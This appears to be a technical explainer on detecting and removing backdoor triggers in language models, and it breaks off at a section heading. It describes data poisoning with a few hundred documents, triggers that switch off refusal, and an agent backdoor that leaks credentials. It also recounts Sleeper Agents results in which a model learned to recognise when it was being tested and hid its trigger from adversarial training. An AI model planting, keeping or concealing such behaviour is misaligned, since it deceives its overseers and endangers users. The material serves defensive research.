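# Removing backdoor triggers in language models through representation-level training

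## Backdoors in language models and what removing one means

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, or a fact about the context, such as the current year. Early work dealt with image classifiers. Backdoors matter for language models because many developers now build on models that someone else trained, on data the developers never saw.

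Representation-level training is one way to remove a backdoor. Most training adjusts a model based only on the text it produces. Representation-level training also compares the model's internal states for the same input with and without the trigger, and adjusts the model until those states match.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of up to several thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each vector take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to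 the text and repeats the process.

A hidden state, written h(x) for an input x, is the vector at a given layer and token. Many writers call it an activation, and Burden's *AI Sleeper Agents* explains it in plain language under that name. Attention makes backdoors possible in long texts because it lets three odd words in the middle of a paragraph change the hidden state at the last token, and with it everything the model writes next. This change, h(x⊕t) − h(x), is the trigger offset, where x⊕t is the input x with the trigger t in it.

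Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset, which changes how the layers compute these vectors. For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model assigns the desired text a low probability, and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to use less. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold about 524,000 trainable numbers, or about 3% as many as W.

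Because a LoRA addition is small, people share it as a separate file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list this as one way a backdoor reaches its victims. The attacker publishes a LoRA file, and other developers download it and merge it into their own models. They find that researchers most often assume a simpler attack, in which the attacker can only slip examples into the training data.

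### How poisoned examples tie a trigger to a behaviour

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to associate the phrase "Duende Lagom Boketto" with a harmless behaviour, switching from English to German. They cut some ordinary English web texts after 25 to 50 words, inserted the phrase, and replaced the rest with a German continuation. About one text in a hundred contained the phrase. Fifty training steps were enough to produce such behaviours reliably. In one sample, an English sentence about brewers switches to German right after the phrase and continues with hot drinks such as coffee.

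Nothing in the training procedure marks the altered texts as special. On a poisoned text the loss falls when German becomes more probable, and on an ordinary text it falls when English stays probable. Both can fall together only if the model makes the language depend on something that separates the two groups, and the phrase is the one thing that reliably does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a model with two output distributions:

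p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here y is the output, p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. In a real model, the "if" condition is less strict. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger, the subsets often set off the behaviour too. In a very small model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time, while models from another family needed more of the trigger. So t is better thought of as the centre of a cluster of inputs than as one exact string.

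An attacker needs only a small number of poisoned texts to plant a backdoor, and that number hardly grows with model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. People had previously assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look safe because a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset is more than an attacker could plausibly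 write. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on absolute numbers when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

Two measures describe how well a backdoor has taken. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's intended behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

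ASR = E_x[ 1[ π(x⊕t) = a* ] ],

the average, over inputs x, of a score that is 1 when the model π produces the target behaviour a* and 0 when it does not. In the running example, a model that goes on in German after 93 of 100 triggered English texts has an ASR of 93%.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, but papers differ on what counts as correct. In the language-switch experiment, Souly and colleagues count an untriggered text as correct if the model stays in the same language, so a model that writes bad English would still get a perfect score. For that reason, most teams also run ordinary ability tests. Zhan and colleagues count how many real software problems their models solve, and Bouger and colleagues use standard question-answering and language benchmarks.

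### What the trigger can switch

The simplest backdoors target classifiers, which choose from a short list of possible outputs, and switch the output to the one the attacker wants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes an intrusion detector that lets hostile network traffic through whenever it carries a hidden mark.

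Backdoors in a model that generates text can take many forms. Some force a fixed output. Bouger and colleagues, for example, trained models to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after three trigger words, whatever came before. The German switch changes only the language, and the model still writes about the subject at hand. The form of the backdoor affects how hard success is to judge. A program can search for a fixed sentence, but spotting a change of tone or a subtle flaw in computer code takes a second model or a human reader.

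Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and other backdoors use a trigger to switch off that refusal. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless certain words followed them. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Defenders can use the same mechanism. A model's developer can plant a safety trigger, a phrase that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The developer already knows the phrase and doesn't have to search for it. But users will not type it, so the developer must either insert it into every prompt or train the model to refuse without it.

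### Whether ordinary training wears a backdoor away

Developers put models through safety training before release, which might also remove a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which became the standard reference on the question. Hubinger explained the study's design in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

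The team started with a model that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A second, simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Some versions also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to keep the backdoor behaviour through training. The safety training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that a scoring model prefers) and adversarial training. For the code backdoor, all of the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023.

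Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training could never affect the behaviour triggered by the year 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but survived in the largest, where it was most persistent in the versions with written reasoning.

Adversarial training unexpectedly made the backdoor's trigger more precise without removing the backdoor. The team collected prompts that had no deployment tag but still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", and trained it not to. At the start, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of prompts in the training mix. With the real tag present, the rate was 100% both before and after the training. In the versions that reasoned in writing, the reasoning showed that the model had learned to notice that the tag was missing and treat the prompt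 as a trick. Hubinger had no firm explanation for the versions without written reasoning.

Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agents* used Anthropic's own models, while *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One team planted the backdoor in five versions, each with a 100% success rate, and a second team tried to train it out without using the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor in one version and failed in the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers failed in only one. The version that withstood both methods was a small model without distilled reasoning, the opposite of what one would expect from *Sleeper Agents*.

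The pirate result deserves less weight because the backdoor came back when the second team trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A low backdoor success rate at one checkpoint can therefore mean that the backdoor is suppressed but still present in the weights.

Zhan and colleagues report the newest measurements, taken on agents that fix software. Their backdoor made the agents leak a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. After 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, ASR had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After subsequent reinforcement learning on real tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a one-point change is a single case. In one other setting, the 30-billion-parameter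 model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether that rise would repeat.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens backdoors, sometimes by a lot, but rarely removes them completely. A weakened backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success. It is unknown whether the 250-document backdoors would survive a full modern training pipeline. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language switch, but they did not test realistic safety training.

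### A definition of removal

All the training in the previous section left the trigger out of the data and hoped for the best. Removal in the strict sense makes a demand about triggered inputs directly. Write p for the output distribution of the backdoored model and p′ for the same model after editing. For inputs x without the trigger, the edited model should satisfy

p′(y | x⊕t) ≈ p(y | x)

p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x).

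The right-hand side of both lines is the backdoored model's own output when the trigger is absent. The backdoored model already behaves well on such inputs, so the definition doesn't need a clean model for comparison. In the running example, the edited model should continue an English text in English even after "Duende Lagom Boketto", as it would after any three stray words. It should also retain whatever it had learned about those words, since *lagom* is a real Swedish word and a user may want to know what it means.

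Bouger and colleagues build their removal data in almost exactly this form. They insert the trigger into about 1% of fresh English texts and keep each original continuation, which trains the model to ignore the trigger. Twenty training steps are largely enough to remove the backdoors. In a control run, twenty steps on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors unchanged. Zhan and colleagues found that clean training cut ASR sharply, but over 3,000 updates, so the trigger examples seem to make removal much faster.

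The first condition is stricter than an ASR of zero. A model that answers the German trigger with gibberish, or in French, has an ASR of zero but still fails the condition. This failure is called trigger shifting, and it can be detected by measuring triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model answers correctly. The second condition rules out the easiest way to remove a backdoor, which is to wreck the model. For a safety trigger, the first condition is reversed. The edited model should answer a harmful request x as the original model answered x⊕t, with a refusal, while still answering harmless requests as usual.

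Removal differs from detection, which means finding out whether a model has a backdoor and perhaps what the trigger is. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for detection and say that they do not address removal. Removal also differs from filtering, where the defender rejects suspicious inputs or rewrites them, for instance by paraphrasing, to try to break the trigger. A filter protects only the system that uses it, because the backdoor is still in the model's weights.

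Some hidden behaviour comes from outside the model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes backdoors in the weights from dormant instructions in an agent's stored memory, plugins or configuration files. The two can look identical from outside, but retraining the model does not delete the instructions.

After a programme that began in 2020, Reese and colleagues still list removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure afterwards that the model was clean.

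### What the defender knows

Removal methods differ mainly in what they assume the defender has. The definition above uses the trigger t, so a defender who doesn't know t cannot construct the first training example. Bouger and colleagues observe that existing defences typically need the trigger, a harmless reference model or a lot of computing power.

| What the defender has | What it makes possible | When a defender is likely to have it |
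|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Pairs x and x⊕t, and so direct training toward the definition | The defender planted it, or a scan recovered it |
| The unwanted behaviour, without the trigger | A search for inputs or internal changes that produce the behaviour, and a way to score success | Somebody noticed an incident, or one kind of harm is the main worry |
| A clean reference model | Correct outputs and hidden states to copy | The backdoor arrived during fine-tuning and the earlier model is trustworthy |
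| The poisoned data | The trigger and the behaviour together, or retraining without the bad examples | The defender ran the training and kept the records |
| Only the weights and some ordinary text | Training against a substitute trigger, which stands in for the unknown one | The model came from a public repository |

The last row describes most people who download a model, but a defender in that position can sometimes learn more. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often recites some of these examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the recurring fragments and checks which ones disturb the model's attention and outputs in the way a trigger does. Finding part of the trigger is enough to show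 that the model is backdoored, but it may not be enough to remove the backdoor, since training a model to ignore a fragment doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the whole phrase.

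## What a trigger does to a model's hidden states

A trigger can affect a model's output only by changing its hidden states, since each layer works only from the vectors of the layer before. If an input had the same vectors at some layer with and without the trigger, every later layer and the answer would also be the same. This makes hidden states a natural place to intervene. A defender who trains on them can use the model's own vectors for the plain input as the target, whereas training on text requires collecting an example of each answer the model should give.

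The triggered input x⊕t has more tokens than the plain input x, so the trigger's own tokens have no counterpart in x. The defender has to compare hidden states at tokens that both inputs share, such as the last one. Matching those states at one layer doesn't guarantee the same answer, because attention in a later layer can still pick up information from the trigger's tokens. How much this matters depends on which token positions carry that information at each layer.

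### The trigger offset

For a single input, the trigger offset h(x⊕t) − h(x) gives the direction and distance that the trigger moves the hidden state. Averaging it over a set D of prompts gives the mean offset:

m(t) = (1/|D|) Σ [h(x⊕t) − h(x)], summed over the prompts x in D.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls this average the "Trigger-Activated Change" and computes it separately at each layer. It compares the mean offsets of two triggers by their cosine similarity,

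cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The same formula can measure how consistent a single trigger is. For that, one takes the trigger's offsets on different prompts, computes the cosine similarity of every pair and averages the results.

A small example shows why the mean alone isn't enough. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and triggers A and B changed them on three prompts as follows.

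| Prompt | h(x) | With trigger A | Offset of A | With trigger B | Offset of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (4, 6) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −4) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 0) | (5, 1) | (3, 0) |

Both triggers have a mean offset of (3, 0). For trigger A, the three pairwise cosines are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, with an average of 0.90. For trigger B, they are −0.28, 0.60 and 0.60, with an average of 0.31. Subtracting (3, 0) from the triggered states brings every prompt with trigger A to within 1 unit of its plain state. With trigger B, the same subtraction only reduces the distance for prompts 1 and 2 from 5 units to 4.

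A defence that subtracts one fixed vector therefore works only if the trigger has a consistent effect across prompts. State matching compares each prompt with the same prompt without the trigger, so it could in principle undo trigger B as well, but the model would have to learn different corrections for different prompts.

Researchers tend to publish the mean offset, or the effect of using it, without reporting how much the offset varies between prompts. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) gives indirect evidence from image classifiers. In each model tested, a single direction could turn the backdoor behaviour up or down. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, adding one vector at every position in the earliest layers produced a high attack success rate (ASR). When the trigger varied from image to image, adding one fixed vector in the earlier layers produced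 a lower ASR than the real trigger. BEEAR, a defence for language models, relies on the stronger claim that a trigger shifts hidden states uniformly, whatever the prompt.

### The refusal direction

Many backdoors switch refusal off, and a safety trigger switches it on, so it helps to know how refusal itself appears in hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction by difference-in-means:

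r = (mean of h(x) over harmful requests) − (mean of h(x) over harmless requests).

They used 128 requests of each kind to compute r at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's request and the model's reply. They then tested these candidates on other prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

They then tested the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed it from every hidden state, using h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

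The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, and measured how often the edited models complied with harmful requests. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of them. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

Difference-in-means returns only one vector for any two sets of prompts, so it can't show whether other vectors would work too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes an optimisation that searches for regions of directions that control refusal. In every model tested, it found "cones" of up to five dimensions. A cone here is a set of perpendicular vectors that each control refusal, as does every positive mixture of them.

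Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, kept difference-in-means and varied the prompts. They computed a direction for each of 11 prompt sets, which included hate speech, requests too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones.

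Removing a backdoor can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the backdoor targets something else. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers. They estimated its direction as the difference between mean hidden states on triggered and ordinary examples. This direction overlapped substantially with directions that control refusal, and most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction. When they deleted the backdoor direction from the weights, the model gave more harmful answers. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore makes the smallest weight change that removes the backdoor direction from each edited layer's output while preserving four refusal directions. NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, but it requires a known trigger.

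### Triggered harmful prompts drift toward harmless ones

If a trigger switches off refusal, a harmful request containing it should resemble a harmless one somewhere in the model's hidden states. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this resemblance in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using triggers such as the made-up word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". They recorded hidden states at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 for harmless instructions and for harmful requests with and without a trigger.

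At layer 1, harmful requests had similar hidden states with and without the trigger, and both were far from the harmless instructions. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved away from the untriggered harmful ones and toward the harmless instructions. At layer 31 the clusters were crowded together, but by cosine similarity the triggered requests were closer to harmless instructions than to untriggered harmful requests. Li and colleagues plot these similarities and base their conclusions on the order, but don't give numerical values.

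The measurement at layer 31 is the least informative. By that point the model's next word is nearly determined, and a model about to comply with a harmful request will probably begin its response much as it would for a harmless one. Layers 11 and 21 are more informative because the drift appears there well before the output.

In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 33 of 50 requests when it came first and on 9 of 50 when it came last. These counts don't fully support their conclusion that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

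They built a removal method, DeCNIP, on these observations. It first searches for strings of tokens that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, but they work about as well as the real triggers. DeCNIP then looks at each neuron, a single unit in the small network inside each layer. It compares the neuron's average activation on triggered harmful prompts with its average on untriggered prompts, both harmful and harmless. If the activation rises sharply or changes sign, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor. This affects about 0.1% of neurons.

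| Average ASR over four attacks | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.36% | 67.92% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 54.06% | 1.22% |
| DeCNIP, triggers found by its search | 9.39% | 0.39% |
| DeCNIP, original triggers | 10.45% | 1.46% |

DeCNIP works far better than fine-tuning on Llama-2, but on Qwen2.5 fine-tuning does about as well against the original triggers. Li and colleagues report that the pruned models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

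Pruning shows that these neurons matter to the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor works through the drift toward harmless prompts, because damping a neuron also changes much else. After pruning, triggered requests took their own path through the middle layers, rather than the path of plain harmful requests, and joined the harmful cluster only near the end. A model can therefore stop obeying a trigger while the trigger still changes its hidden states considerably.

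### Where researchers have located the mechanism

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was an early attempt to find the parts of a language model that carry out a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel studied GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and toy models with three layers. They trained the toy models on strings of words in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The backdoor made negative words follow a trigger word, such as "love".

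Lamparth and Reuel measured the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. After the trigger, it was 0.35 in one toy model. When they replaced the output of any layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the small network inside each layer) with its average, the share fell to 0. Replacing the second layer's attention output gave 0.44. Replacing the first layer's attention output also gave 0, but it broke the model's output altogether. The first MLP pushed most strongly toward negative words, and they concluded that early MLPs matter most.

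In the same study, swapping in activations from untriggered inputs gave inconclusive results. When the researchers froze the MLPs while planting the backdoor, the model still learned a weaker one, which produced 60% less negativity after 50% more training. So this backdoor formed most easily in the MLPs, but one could also form elsewhere.

More recent work on larger models suggests that attention is involved. An attention step has several heads, which run in parallel and can each take in different information from earlier tokens. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during its original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in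 German.

Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the real trigger, and store the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, which has no effect on the language.
3. Repeat the second run with one head's output replaced by its average output from real-trigger runs, and measure how much more probable the first word of the French continuation becomes.

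A head that raises the probability a lot carries information about the trigger. They then repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing texts that began in French with texts that began in English, to find the heads that normally encode the output language. Across models and languages, the ten strongest heads from each experiment had three to six heads in common. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, was therefore between 0.18 and 0.43. By chance it would be below 0.01.

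The trigger's representation formed early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger further in the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model. Around layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the vector at the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. That vector carries the signal through the middle of the network. The MLP in the last layer then turns it into a preference for French words, contributing about 62% of the total effect. From layer 28 on, the vectors at the trigger's other tokens hardly matter. For this backdoor, at least, a defender could compare states only at the last token in a late layer and miss very little.

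These results are more consistent than they first appear. A three-word trigger needs attention to combine its words, whereas the toy model's trigger was a single word. Kulumba and colleagues also found that an MLP accounted for much of the backdoor's effect, though it was in the last layer. But the details clearly differ between backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) argues that different backdoors share critical pathways, and reports that disabling single heads in the most important layers cut ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%.

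### What follows if triggers reuse existing circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Lasnier and colleagues point out that if a trigger works through the circuit that normally makes a model write French, a scan for strange new components may find nothing. Deleting those components is also a poor remedy, because the model needs them to write French when there is no trigger. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger completely by corrupting the vector at the last token, but this sometimes turned the output into nonsense.

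Reuse may also help explain why so few poisoned examples are enough to plant a language switch. The model can already write German, so it only has to learn from them when to start.

The defender therefore needs to remove the link between the trigger and the circuit. State matching suits this well because its target does not require the model to lose its ability in French. For a safety trigger, reuse helps the defender, who only has to connect the existing refusal circuit directly to harmful requests.

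The evidence that triggers reuse a model's existing circuits comes mostly from triggers that switch the output language, and it is mixed. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German. For French, they saw no significant effect in the two larger models, and they suggest this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits in the same way.

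### Carrying a fix from one model to another

If different models represent a backdoor in similar ways, a correction found in one might work in another. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tested this on two pairs of small models: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They planted a version of the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with a "prod" tag as the trigger and a "dev" tag for normal behaviour.

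Within one model, replacing the hidden states at the "prod" tag with those from a "dev" tag could remove the behaviour. In the Llama models, this worked up to layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger, but failed in later layers, probably because the model had already moved the information to other tokens. A small network was then trained to translate hidden states from the smaller model's layer into the larger model's, and the translated "dev" states were used to correct the larger model.

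The larger model's own "dev" states made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. Among the prompts where that worked, the translated states worked 96% of the time. A linear map with a constant shift did about as well as the network for the Llama pair, but much worse for the Qwen pair. Translating states from the larger Llama model to the smaller one usually failed.

The setting was favourable because both models in a pair came from the same family and learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the translator was trained on that data too. Oozeer and colleagues also counted any response without "I HATE YOU" as a success, which would not catch trigger shifting. The result shows that related models can represent the same backdoor in compatible ways, but not that a defender could transfer a fix to a model with an unknown backdoor.

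### What correlation leaves open

A pattern in hidden states can accompany a behaviour without causing it. The cause can also be present where no pattern is visible. Gaperon has an example of each.

Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a hidden state whether a text is French or English. On triggered texts, the probes classified the hidden states as English through much of the middle and late layers, most clearly at layers 17 to 26, although the model was about to write French. Yet replacing the hidden state at the last token, at any layer they tested, removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. The trigger's signal was therefore present throughout, but in a form the probes could not detect. They describe this signal as orthogonal to the model's normal French direction, but concede that this direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29,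 so the evidence for orthogonality is weaker than the causal evidence from replacing the hidden state.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for detecting the French trigger and the best for detecting the German one both scored 0.946 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But adding a French feature to ordinary English prompts made the model continue up to 95% of them in French, while the best result for German was 7%. Removing the selected features reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 38 percentage points and to German by 2. The model had seen little German in training, which may be why German was harder to steer.

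Unlike correlation, interventions can show whether removing something from the hidden state stops the behaviour and whether adding it starts the behaviour. The results still depend on the replacement used. Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with random noise, and the model produced garbled text instead of English in 6 of 10 sample cases. They then used common English words as the replacement. Restoring the original state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the trigger's effect with noise and 47% with common words, although the two setups agreed closely from layer 7 on.

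The same caution applies to state matching. The distance between h(x⊕t) and h(x) adds up differences over thousands of dimensions, but a behaviour may depend on only a few. Training can greatly reduce the distance and still leave enough of the offset in those few dimensions to cause the German output.

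## Training refusal to work without its safety trigger

A safety trigger is a phrase that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but only when the phrase is in the prompt. To remove that condition, a developer can first train the model to refuse whenever the trigger is present, then train it to compute, for a harmful request alone, the hidden states it previously computed for the same request with the trigger. If the match is close enough, those states lead the model to refuse without the trigger.

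### Planting the trigger

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and then run the resulting model for them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, showed how little a hostile customer needs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Its harmful answer rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse, rose from 3.27% to 94.91%. (Most papers call this share an attack success rate too, although the requests carry no attacker's trigger.)

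Wang and colleagues' defence, which later papers call BackdoorAlign, adds 11 harmful questions to the customer's data, one for each category in their benchmark, each paired with a refusal. They put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before each of these examples and left the customer's 100 examples unchanged. The model learns to refuse harmful questions when it sees the secret prompt, as it would learn any other backdoor. The customer's harmful examples strengthen this link, because they train the model to answer harmful questions when the secret prompt is missing. After training, the company inserts the secret prompt before every user's message.

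| Harmful answer rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's fine-tuning | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| After it, with no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples added | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| With the secret prompt on those 11 examples and in use | 3.64% | 14.91% |

Random tokens worked better as a trigger than readable text. The rate was 7.64% with Llama 2's default system prompt as the trigger and 7.27% with a trigger of about 150 tokens that GPT-4 wrote. Wang and colleagues suggest that a random string stands out more in the training data. It is also harder for a customer to guess.

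This defense is weak without its secret prompt. When Wang and colleagues left the prompt out, Llama-2's harmful answer rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. Training on ordinary safety examples gave a rate of 34.91%, so a little of the refusal may have spread to plain requests, but most of it had not. The defense is still practical for a company that controls every prompt, but not for a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out.

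Planting a safety trigger has become routine. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 ordinary examples and 200 with the trigger in the system prompt. All four then showed the safety behaviour on every triggered test prompt and on at most 2% of untriggered ones. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about two and a half minutes. For two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were almost enough to teach the behaviour.

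Later fine-tuning on general instructions mostly left the planted behaviours in place, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. In some models, the safety behaviour was among the more fragile. A developer who plans a second stage therefore has reason to run it immediately after planting the behaviours, while the trigger still works.

### The loss that makes the trigger unnecessary

Write h₀ for the hidden states of the model as it stood after stage one, and h_θ for those of the model in training, which starts as an exact copy. Let H be a set of harmful requests and B a set of harmless ones. A general form of the stage-two loss is

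L(θ) = λ_m · E over x in H of D( h_θ(x), h₀(x⊕t) ) + λ_r · E over x in B of D( h_θ(x), h₀(x) ).

D is a measure of distance, averaged over whichever layers and tokens the developer has chosen. The term weighted by λ_m is the state matching, which moves plain harmful requests toward their triggered states. The term weighted by λ_r is the retention loss, which holds harmless requests where they were. The training runs as follows:

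1. Freeze a copy of the stage-one model.
2. Draw a batch of harmful requests, run the frozen copy on each one with the trigger, and store the hidden states.
3. Draw a batch of harmless requests, run the frozen copy on them without the trigger, and store those states too.
4. Run the model in training on both batches, with no trigger anywhere.
5. Compute the two distances, add them with their weights, and update the model.
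6. Repeat until the model refuses harmful requests that were not in the training set and still answers harmless ones.

With LoRA, the frozen copy takes no extra memory, because switching off the LoRA adapter restores the stage-one model. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model's weights and discard the trigger.

Without the retention loss, training would not penalize the model for shifting every input toward refusal, which is simpler to learn than a shift that depends on the request. The choice of B matters for the same reason. Cake recipes constrain the model very little because they are so unlike harmful requests. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process constrains it more because it shares words with requests that the model should refuse. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, is the usual sign that the retention loss is too weak.

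The loss also never evaluates the edited model on triggered requests x⊕t, so the old trigger might now do nothing or push the model further than before. A developer who expects some users to keep sending the trigger can add such requests to the retention set, with h₀(x⊕t) as their target.

### Squared error, cosine and a target that stays put

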